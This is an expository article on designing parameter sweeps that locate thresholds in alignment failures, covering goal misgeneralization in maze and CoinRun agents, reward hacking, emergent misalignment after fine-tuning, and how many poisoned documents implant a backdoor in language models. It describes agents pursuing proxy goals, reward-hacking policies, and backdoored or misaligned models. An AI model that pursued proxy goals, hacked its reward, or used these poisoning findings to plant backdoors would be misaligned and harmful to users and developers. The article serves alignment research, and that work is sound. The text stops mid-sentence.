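# Designing parameter sweeps that can locate thresholds in alignment failures

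## What a threshold in an alignment failure is

An alignment failure occurs when a trained AI model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, often even though it is able to do what they wanted. Some of these failures depend on a quantity the developers control. For example, a model may learn something other than the intended behaviour unless it sees enough informative situations in training. The threshold is the value of that quantity at which models start or stop failing. Researchers look for it with a parameter sweep, in which they train many models with different values of the quantity and record which ones fail. Each training run takes time and money, so researchers can do only a limited number and must choose which values to test.

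A run is one complete training of one model. A hyperparameter is a quantity people choose before the run starts, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the number of training steps or the make-up of the training data. A setting is one value of the quantity under study. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices within a run, including the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs at the same setting with different seeds produce different models, and near a threshold one may fail while the other does not. A sweep is a set of runs at different settings, used to measure how an outcome changes.

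### Two failures that depend on the training data

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, using agents that learn from rewards. In its version of the game CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. An agent that died on the way or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to all learning systems and added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal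 in the new situation. It also observes that when two solutions do equally well in training, random effects such as the initial weights help decide which one a run ends with. The result can also depend on earlier stages of training, which matters because developers now train large models in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), maze agents trained on one goal and then on another kept values from the first stage after the second.

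Whether an agent can learn the intended goal depends on the levels it sees in training. In a distinguishing level, the intended goal and a proxy goal (a substitute that usually leads to the same actions) call for different behaviour. For example, if the cheese in a maze is usually in the top-left corner, a maze with the cheese elsewhere distinguishes "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that gives some reason to expect a threshold in the share of such levels. If the agent's return (the reward it collects, with later rewards discounted) is scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average shortfall is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels in training.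 In practice, training finds only an approximate optimum, with a return within some ε of the best possible. Whenever α ≤ ε, training may therefore produce the proxy-following agent. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't give its probability, so finding the threshold requires training agents and counting how many fail.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in language models in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes (fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training) and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, kept the fine-tuning data at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples when these were subtly wrong health advice, but took 75% when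 they were insecure code. The effect also varies between models and between random seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Only two models became misaligned on both seeds, and three more did on one seed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated bad and good financial advice and at first saw the model recover almost at once and stay aligned. After they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, they could misalign the recovered model again. A threshold in the share of bad data is therefore specific to a model and a data set.

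### The failure curve

The failure probability at a setting x, written p(x), is the share of runs that would produce a failing model if we did an enormous number of runs at x, each with its own seed. We can't observe p(x) directly, because each run only shows whether one model failed, and a handful of runs gives a rough estimate.

The threshold is the setting at which p(x) equals a target that the researcher states beforehand. A threshold reported without its target is incomplete. A target of 50% is convenient because it marks the middle of the change, but a developer who wants a margin of safety may care more about 10% or 1%. This definition comes from psychophysics, which measures how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* defines the threshold as the stimulus strength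 at which the proportion of correct responses reaches a target.

A common model for such a curve is the logistic function:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/s))

It has two parameters. To see what they do, solve for x:

x = m + s · ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 50% the logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so x = m. The parameter m is the midpoint, and changing it shifts the curve sideways without altering its shape. The scale s stretches or compresses the curve around the midpoint. At p = 90% the logarithm is ln 9, about 2.2, and at p = 10% it is −2.2, so the distance between those two settings, called the transition width, is 2 × 2.2 × s, or 4.4s. The slope at the midpoint is 1/(4s), so halving s doubles the steepness. The 1% threshold lies 4.6s from the midpoint, about twice as far out as the 10% threshold, and that distance matters to anyone who wants failures to be rare.

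Many training quantities range over several factors of ten, so it makes sense to let x be the base-10 logarithm of such a quantity. The scale s then counts factors of ten. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* uses a curve of this form, with separate parameters for threshold and spread. Conventions for the width differ. *Visuomotor decision-making through multifeature convergence in the larval zebrafish hindbrain* defines the width as the distance from 20% to 80%, which is 2.8s, more than a third smaller than the 10% to 90% width of the same curve.

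The plain logistic curve also assumes that the failure rate approaches 100% at one end and 0% at the other. Psychophysicists relax this assumption by adding a guess rate (correct answers by luck) and a lapse rate (errors unrelated to the stimulus). If one training run in twenty fails for some reason unrelated to x, the curve levels off at 5% and there is no 1% threshold to find. An agent can also succeed by luck. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that acted as if it couldn't see the coin would run into it anyway.

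### Jumps, slopes and gradual rises

In a sharp jump, p(x) goes from 0 to 1 at a single setting. The width is zero, every target gives the same threshold, and one run on each side is enough to show the behavior on that side. A steep slope has a small but nonzero width, within which runs at the same setting give different results. In a gradual rise, the width is comparable to the whole range under study, so the measured threshold depends mostly on the choice of target.

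Suppose the range covers five factors of ten. With s = 0.01 of a factor of ten, the 10% and 50% thresholds differ by about 5%, and the curve is a jump for most purposes. With s = 0.25, they differ by a factor of 3.5. With s = 1, they differ by a factor of nearly 160, and a developer would learn very little about where failures become rare from a report that "the threshold is 0.03". A sweep with one run at each factor of ten cannot distinguish the jump from a moderately steep slope, since both would usually give a block of failures followed by a block of successes.

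The severity of each model's misalignment can also change gradually. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, in most of their cases, misalignment grew steadily, roughly as a logarithm, as the training loss fell. They measured severity as an average over many answers. The failure probability p(x) is instead based on counting the models that fail, which requires a severity cutoff. p(x) can rise steeply even when severity increases smoothly, if nearly all seeds cross the cutoff at about the same setting.

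### Phase transitions and the effect of seeds

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) was an early systematic search for sudden alignment failures. It studied reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the gap between the reward its designers wrote and the outcome they wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty "proxy" rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxy rewards and scored them on the true reward. They mainly varied model capacity, changing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. As checks, they also varied training time in the Atari game, the resolution of the agent's actions in the traffic task, and the noise in its observations in the COVID task.

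For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as model size grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in the agent's behavior. Pan and colleagues called these cases phase transitions. Their clearest example is a highway merge where the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks let the car they controlled join the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping it raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models would not catch every such change.

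Pan and colleagues averaged the true reward over 5 to 32 rollouts, or repeated trials of one trained agent, for the policies in their anomaly-detection benchmark. This averaging reduces the noise from testing but not the noise from training. The paper does not describe retraining at the same model size with new seeds, so its transition lines locate the change in behaviour for one collection of trained agents.

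Later work suggests that this distinction matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with language-model architectures from hundreds of seeds, on tasks that included adding longer numbers than the training data contained. Performance jumped at some model size for certain seeds and rose smoothly for others. Runs at one size tended to fall into two clusters, good and bad, so the share of seeds that succeeded mostly changed gradually with size. The jump in a single series of runs was real, since each model either had the skill or lacked it, but the model size at which it appeared was partly luck. The share did change abruptly at one point, a minimum size below which no seed succeeded.

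They studied capabilities, and only repeated runs could settle whether reward hacking in the traffic task behaves the same way. Still, I would read a published phase transition from one run per setting as evidence of roughly where the transition is, but not of how wide it is. Agreement between seeds far from the threshold does not reveal the width either. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralized consistently across seeds, but the training levels gave the agents little or no reason to prefer the intended goal, so p(x) should be close to 1 there anyway.

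### Searching for a threshold and tuning

Most sweeps in machine learning are for tuning, which means finding the best setting. A tuner can abandon a region after one or two bad runs and use the remaining runs where results are good. A threshold search needs runs on both sides of the change, including runs that produce bad models. Two neighbouring tested settings with different outcomes form a bracket, and the threshold presumably lies between them. If every run succeeds, or every run fails, a researcher can conclude at most that the threshold lies somewhere beyond the settings tried.

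Suppose goal misgeneralization becomes steadily rarer as the share of distinguishing levels rises. Someone who tunes for the fewest failures will move towards a share of 1 and stop there. They will have an excellent agent but won't know whether a share of 0.5 or 0.05 would have been enough. Repeated runs also serve a different purpose in a threshold search. Someone tuning mostly wants to average out differences between seeds, whereas someone searching for a threshold wants to find a setting where half the runs fail.

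In their work on early stopping, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning on insecure code, compared them with copies of a model fine-tuned on secure code, and looked for the last copy without a significant loss of alignment. For one seed of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. Someone tuning only for the coding task would have had no reason to stop there. For Qwen3-235B, the last such copy came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

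### The test case

An invented example with a known answer allows a fair comparison of designs. A team trains agents in a maze game and wants to know how rare distinguishing levels can become before the agents learn the proxy goal. The hyperparameter is the share of distinguishing levels in training, which ranges over five orders of magnitude, from 0.00001 to 1. The team can do at most 48 runs. Each run uses a new seed and either fails or does not.

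Failure falls as the share rises, so the curve is the mirror image of the one above, and the minus sign in the exponent disappears:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − m)/s))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the share. The midpoint m is about −1.52, which corresponds to a share of 0.03, and s is 0.25 on the same log scale, but the team doesn't know either value.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Failure probability |
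|---|---|
| 0.00001 | above 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | above 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 87% |
| 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

The transition width is 4.4 × 0.25, or 1.1 factors of ten, so failure probability drops from 90% at a share of about 0.0085 to 10% at about 0.11. The 1% threshold is at about 0.42, fourteen times the midpoint. If a team found the midpoint exactly and doubled it for safety, roughly a quarter of its agents would still fail.

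The midpoint has some basis in experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents under a standard training method misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training in two of their games and around 1% in the third, and 0.03 is about halfway between the two on a logarithmic axis. The scale, s, and the logistic shape are assumptions. If s were 0.05, the whole transition would fit between shares of about 0.023 and 0.039, and it would look like a jump in most sweeps.

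## Sweeps that look for the onset of goal misgeneralization

The two 2022 papers that established goal misgeneralization both included small sweeps, but neither was designed to locate a threshold. Langosco and colleagues wanted to see how consistent the failure was, and Shah and colleagues were testing whether more varied training data would prevent it. The settings they chose suit those questions but leave wide gaps around the point where failures begin. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues narrowed the gap with a sweep spanning four orders of magnitude.

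### Random coins in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random place during training. Each run covered 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on one GPU.

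*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports two kinds of failure separately. The first is how often the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. The second is how often it missed the coin but still reached the end on levels with randomly placed coins. Reward alone would not have distinguished the two, because an agent that dies early earns as little as one that runs past the coin.

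Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. The smallest nonzero share tested was 2%. If 2% is enough, the threshold lies between 0 and 2%, a range with no lower end on a logarithmic axis. The threshold could be one level in a hundred or one in a million.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. They also watched the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. If success had been defined as collecting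 half the coins, this agent would have passed, and a sweep would have found no failures at any setting. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their scores differ considerably from those of the 2022 study, which used a different baseline, so a cutoff from one paper can't simply be applied to the other.

Langosco and colleagues ran a second sweep in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. A little variation in every maze was not enough, although a few fully random levels had been enough in CoinRun. The games differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but "more diverse training" clearly covers several hyperparameters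 that may have separate thresholds.

### Coin positions and episode lengths

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they varied how far the coin could move. They drew its position uniformly between some starting point and the right-hand end, in increments of 10% of the level's length, and changed the starting point between agents. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere. The coin was away from the end in most of their training levels, so the result is evidence about how large a displacement the agent needs to see, but not about how rare displaced coins can be.

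The results are averages over 10 seeds. From each run, the researchers kept the copy of the model with the highest mean reward at periodic checks and tested it on 1,000 episodes (an episode is one play of a level). This is a reasonable way to get a good agent, but it changes what a threshold search measures, since a run may pass through a good model and end with a worse one.

Their other sweep used a grid game with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the monster disappears. Shields are useless once the monsters have gone. During the first 25 steps monsters are almost always present, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes can do well by always preferring shields. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps and tested all of them on 200 steps. The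 25-step agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, while the 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones.

This places the onset between 25 and 100 steps. The 25-step agents failed only partially, and their behavior fell between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields, so p(x) would depend on how many surplus shields count as a failure.

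For each episode length, they trained 10 agents, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. This average represents a typical agent fairly well but hides rare failures. Suppose one seed in ten fails at some setting. Nearly three times out of four, ten runs will contain at most one failure, and discarding the worst run removes it. A developer looking for the point where the failure rate crosses 10% would therefore usually see no failures at that setting.

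### Three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how rare distinguishing levels were. They wrote three games modelled on those of the 2022 study. In each game, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. One program generates ordinary levels, another generates distinguishing levels, and α is the share of levels from the second program.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Seeds | Training steps |
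|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 8 | 200 million |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 3 | 200 million |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 5 | 400 million |

In Keys and Chests the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Pursuing this goal does little harm when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests the mouse wastes time on keys it can't use.

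The sweep covered values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, plus 0 and 1 as reference points. Each trained agent ran for 512 steps on a batch of 256 distinguishing levels, and the plots show the mean return over seeds. The band around each mean shows one standard error, an estimate of the mean's typical error based on the spread between seeds. With three seeds, this band contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, even if the returns follow a bell curve.

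The agents with α = 1 show how high a score is possible. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the levels from the distinguishing generator are unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These levels teach the agent nothing about the intended goal, so the effective α is slightly below the nominal one, but the error is small compared with a factor of ten. The labels in Keys and Chests are rougher because the researchers classified levels only by the number of keys and chests, although a maze's layout also affects how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal.

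The researchers also checked that low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal. The agents still did well on ordinary levels, except for those in Keys and Chests that had never trained on ordinary levels. The researchers then scored the agents on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, with a reward not used in training, and found high proxy scores where the true scores were low.

### Where ordinary training failed

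The standard method, domain randomization, trains the agent on fresh levels from a fixed mixture. The threshold was near 10% in two games, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and near 1% in a third, Cheese on a Dish.

Even these small shares can amount to many levels. The agent trains in cycles of 32,768 steps, spread over 256 copies of the game. If each copy gets a new level in each cycle, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.00001, the agent meets roughly 16 distinguishing levels in all of training, so it unsurprisingly learns little from them. At α = 0.01, it meets about 16,000. The agents in Cheese in the Corner failed at that setting too, after thousands of levels with the cheese outside the corner.

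### Why a policy with the wrong goal can count as near-optimal

The theorem from the previous section helps explain how an agent can fail after so much contrary evidence. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most α on average in training, so it counts as near-optimal whenever α is no larger than the optimizer's tolerance ε. The proof constructs such an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions.

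In an ordinary level, by definition, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best true return. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal for the proxy goal in every level and still fall more than C short of the best true return in each distinguishing level.

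In deployment, distinguishing levels make up a larger share β, and this policy loses more than C on each of them, so it loses more than βC on average. For example, if α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If C = 0.5 and every level in deployment is distinguishing, it loses more than 0.5 on average there.

The intended policy is also within the tolerance, and the proof does not determine which of the two a run will find. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they chose not to model. They did not measure ε either. Setting ε to 0.1 because failures stopped at about 10% would assume what the theorem is supposed to predict.

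Goal misgeneralization can still occur when α exceeds ε. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the proxy policy earns nothing on distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, an agent that ignored the coins still collected more than half of them. If a proxy policy loses only 0.4 on each distinguishing level, it stays within the tolerance until α reaches 2.5 times ε. This may partly explain the lower threshold in Cheese on a Dish. Taking the dish ends the level in that game, so a mouse that goes for the dish usually earns nothing, whereas in the corner game a mouse can pick up some cheese by accident on its way to the corner. The games also differ in other respects, so this is only a guess.

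An experiment in the appendices shows more directly that the threshold depends on the learner. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiments, six of these grids marked the position of the dish and one marked the cheese. The researchers varied the number of dish grids. With only one, agents trained with domain randomization were fairly robust even at small values of α, but additional dish grids made them much more likely to misgeneralize. The extra grids moved the threshold by making the dish easier to notice. They didn't change the levels, rewards or possible returns, so the proxy policy lost the same amount of return in every version.

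### Regret-based training

A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on distinguishing levels. Regret-based training uses a second program, called the adversary, to find levels with high regret and train the agent on them. The agent then sees far more distinguishing levels than α alone would provide. A second theorem states that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the value of α.

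Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. One stores up to 4,096 levels from the training mixture and replays those with the highest regret, and the other also makes edited copies of them. Calculating regret requires the best possible return on a level. The researchers either estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved there so far or computed it exactly by searching the maze.

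In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations generalized correctly at α = 0.01, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at lower values. The adversary that could edit levels and was given the exact best return succeeded at every positive α tested, in all three games. In Keys and Chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the highest return so far. That is a poor estimate in this game because high returns on distinguishing levels seldom happen by chance.

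Most of these methods still had a threshold, despite the theorem. An adversary can only replay levels that have already turned up, so when distinguishing levels are very rare, it has few to use. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers removed this restriction, the agents generalized correctly even at α = 0. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the game, so a developer who changes the method would have to measure it again.

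### How precisely the sweep locates the thresholds

The paper gives its thresholds to the nearest power of ten, so they are best read as ranges. With ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner, agents failed at 1% and generalized correctly at about 10%, so the threshold lies between those values. For Cheese on a Dish, it lies between 0.1% and 1%.

A bracket this wide is compatible with very different curves. In the invented maze example, the failure probability is 87% at a share of 0.01 and 11% at 0.1. A much steeper curve, with s = 0.05 and a midpoint anywhere between about 0.012 and 0.08, would produce at least as many failures at 0.01 and no more at 0.1. A developer who wants a margin of safety needs to know which curve is correct.

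Narrowing the bracket would take little compute. An ordinary run in Cheese in the Corner takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 48 more runs between 0.01 and 0.1 would take 32 hours of processor time, compared with about 1,200 hours for the main experiments. In CoinRun, where each run takes 30 hours, 48 runs would take 1,440 hours.

The researchers also looked for the share below which the mean return falls, rather than the share that gives a target failure probability. If the return has fully recovered at a 10% share, few seeds fail there, so the figure is closer to the share where the failure probability is 10% than to the share where it is 50%.

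A mean return can also hide a mixture of good and bad agents. Suppose the mean over eight seeds is 0.4. All eight agents might reach the cheese about half as often as they should, or four might nearly always reach it and four never. The standard error would be about 0.15 in the second case (with returns of 0.8 and 0) and much smaller in the first. Both patterns are plausible. For the first seed of each configuration in Cheese in the Corner, the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze and mapped where the agent could find it. Some agents succeeded in most positions but had blind spots, so an agent can fail partially. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze, where changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred. Publishing the return for each seed would show which pattern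 a given sweep produced.

Training length also matters. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps, with three seeds, and tested the agents every 100 million steps. At α = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. The extra training helped less as α decreased, and even the longest runs did not match the results of most regret-based methods at 200 million steps. The shift agrees with the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε.

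It also has a simpler explanation. By the end of the longest runs, an agent at α = 0.001 had met about 12,000 distinguishing levels, not far from the 16,000 that an agent at α = 0.01 meets in 200 million steps. Perhaps the agent needs to meet a certain number of these levels, and their share matters only because it determines how many the agent meets. When every run has the same length, the share and the number rise together, so a sweep over α cannot separate their effects.

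## Choosing what to vary and what to measure

In the maze games, the share and number of distinguishing levels rose together, so the sweep couldn't show which one determines what an agent learns. To separate the effects of two such quantities, researchers have to hold one fixed while varying the other. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave.

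### Number or share

Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which researchers can detect during training.

In one data-poisoning study, researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

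All the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor. The researchers saw no success with 100. Model size made little difference, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. As a share of the training text, the same numbers of documents look very different from one model to the next:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share at 100 documents | Share at 250 documents |
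|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

A sweep over shares would therefore have found a different threshold for every model size. If a team had set the poisoned share at 0.001% for every model, the smallest would have received about 70 poisoned documents and the largest about 1,550. Going by the results above, the poisoning would have failed on the smallest model and worked on the largest, and the team would have concluded that large models are easier to poison. That conclusion is correct for a developer whose training text always contains the same share of bad documents, but it would mislead a developer worried about an attacker who can plant only a certain number.

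The data support a bracket from 100 to 250 documents. Three seeds alone would be weak evidence for either end. If 60% of runs at 100 documents produced a backdoor, none of three seeds would show one about one time in sixteen. But if only the number of documents matters, the eight combinations of model and data are repeats of the same setting, so each end has 24 runs. None of the 24 runs at 100 documents produced a backdoor, so the true rate there is probably below 12%, and all 24 did at 250, so the rate there is probably above 88%. Most of the transition then lies inside the bracket, but its midpoint could be anywhere in it.

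Souly and colleagues checked the choice of axis in a follow-up with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% and plotted the backdoor's success against the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. The curves for different shares nearly coincided, which is good evidence that the number is a better axis than the share. However, it took more poisoned examples to implant the backdoor when many of them fell within the same training update, and the researchers suggest that the number of updates containing such examples may also matter.

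The number was also the main factor when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They ran five experiments at each setting and highlighted the median. The median passes a cutoff when at least three of the five results do, so it is suitable for finding the 50% threshold but would hide a 10% failure rate.

The number of bad examples may not always be the right axis. Clean documents don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model how to respond to it. But good advice directly contradicts bad advice on the same subject, which is a reason to expect the share of bad examples to matter in emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples, so their 25% threshold for health advice could equally be a threshold of 1,500 bad examples, and their 75%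 threshold for code could be one of 4,500. Separate runs that mix 1,500 bad health examples with 1,500, 4,500 and 13,500 good ones would help to separate the effects of number and share.

The same approach would work in the mazes. An agent trained for 200 million steps with 1% distinguishing levels and one trained for 100 million steps with 2% would each encounter about 16,000 such levels. If only that number matters, the two agents should fail equally often, as long as the shorter run is enough to learn the game.

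### Training time as an axis

Sweeping training time takes less compute than sweeping any other variable, because one run can supply dozens of checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through). Rao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 steps when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice.

Their setup followed *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Turner and colleagues, which, according to Rao and colleagues, found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. Turner and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays frozen. The method for finding the transition compares the directions from the adapter's current weights to its weights 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later. The cosine similarity between these directions is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and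 +1 if they turn back the way they came.

Rao and colleagues saw a sudden spike in this measure near step 200 when they first trained the model on bad advice. The spike did not return when they switched to good advice and then back to bad, and across training the measure did not consistently track how often the model gave misaligned answers. A sharp turn in the weights is therefore a reason to test nearby checkpoints more closely, but it does not locate a threshold in behavior.

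Checkpoints from one run also share a seed and most of their training history. If a run saves 40 checkpoints and the model turns bad between steps 200 and 205, the researcher knows the onset for that seed to within five steps but knows almost nothing about p(x), because the onset can come much earlier or later with another seed. A better estimate of p(x) requires more seeds rather than more checkpoints. If four out of ten runs have turned bad by step 100, the estimate of p(x) at step 100 is 40%. The same ten runs also give an estimate at each of the other saved steps, whereas ten finished runs at one setting would give only one point on the curve.

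This works only if models that turn bad stay bad, or if the researcher decides in advance how to count those that recover. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good model, and the errors are independent, 50 tests will flag it at least once 92% of the time. Requiring several bad checkpoints in a row greatly reduces these false alarms.

There is another difficulty if the developer wants to know how long a complete run can safely be. Many training schedules lower the learning rate as the run goes on, so a checkpoint at step 500 of a 1,000-step run is not the same as the final model from a 500-step run. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from a peak η to zero over T steps. By step t, the sum of the learning rates so far is

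η · (t − t²/(2T))

Suppose the learning rate decays linearly from a peak of η to zero. Over a finished run of t steps, the learning rates sum to ηt/2. At step t of a longer run of T steps, the sum is 2 − t/T times as large. This ratio is close to 2 early in the long run and falls to 1.5 halfway through, when the checkpoint's learning rate is still half the peak but the finished short run's has reached zero. A threshold found from checkpoints may therefore come at fewer steps than one found from finished runs.

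Souly and colleagues used a constant learning rate for most of their fine-tuning, which removes this particular difference. When the learning rate changes during training, a researcher can use checkpoints to find the approximate onset, then train a few complete runs on either side of it. A model that fails at a checkpoint may also pass by the end of the run. When Souly and colleagues continued training their Pythia models on clean data, the backdoors slowly weakened.

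### Misaligned answers and internal features

Where a threshold appears can depend as much on what is measured as on which parameter is varied. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, here 2.1 million. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was strongly active in text by morally questionable characters. It appears to help cause misalignment, since strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers and weakening it in misaligned models reduced them.

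The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, for both code and health advice. At that point the models still scored 0% on the misalignment questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, at least 5 and 15 times the share at which the feature became more active.

The right threshold depends on what the developer wants to know. The internal feature could give an early warning, and Wang and colleagues found some support for this use. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored 0% on the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests. But a model that gives no bad answers has not failed by the behavioral definition, even if the feature is more active. The feature's activity also varies by degree, so someone still has to choose how large an increase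 counts.

How much a score of 0% tells us depends on the questions used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues observed misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. If failure means that more than 10% of answers are misaligned, a model with these rates would fail on the 8 questions and pass on the 48.

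Some failures hardly show up on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on cases where selection by sex is appropriate, such as animal breeding. On questions about gender equality among people, the models' misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the 8 standard questions, the same models stayed below 2%, so a sweep that relied on those questions would have missed this threshold.

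### How a cutoff makes a jump

In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. The usual rule, from Betley and colleagues, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is reasonably coherent. This turns a continuous score into a yes or no, which can make a smooth change look sudden. Rao and colleagues connect this to a debate about capabilities, in which Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) showed that some apparent jumps became smooth when measured on a continuous scale.

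For an invented example, suppose the average alignment score falls from 90 to 10 as the amount of bad data grows by four factors of ten, or 20 points per factor. Individual answers scatter around the average μ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of answers below a cutoff c is then

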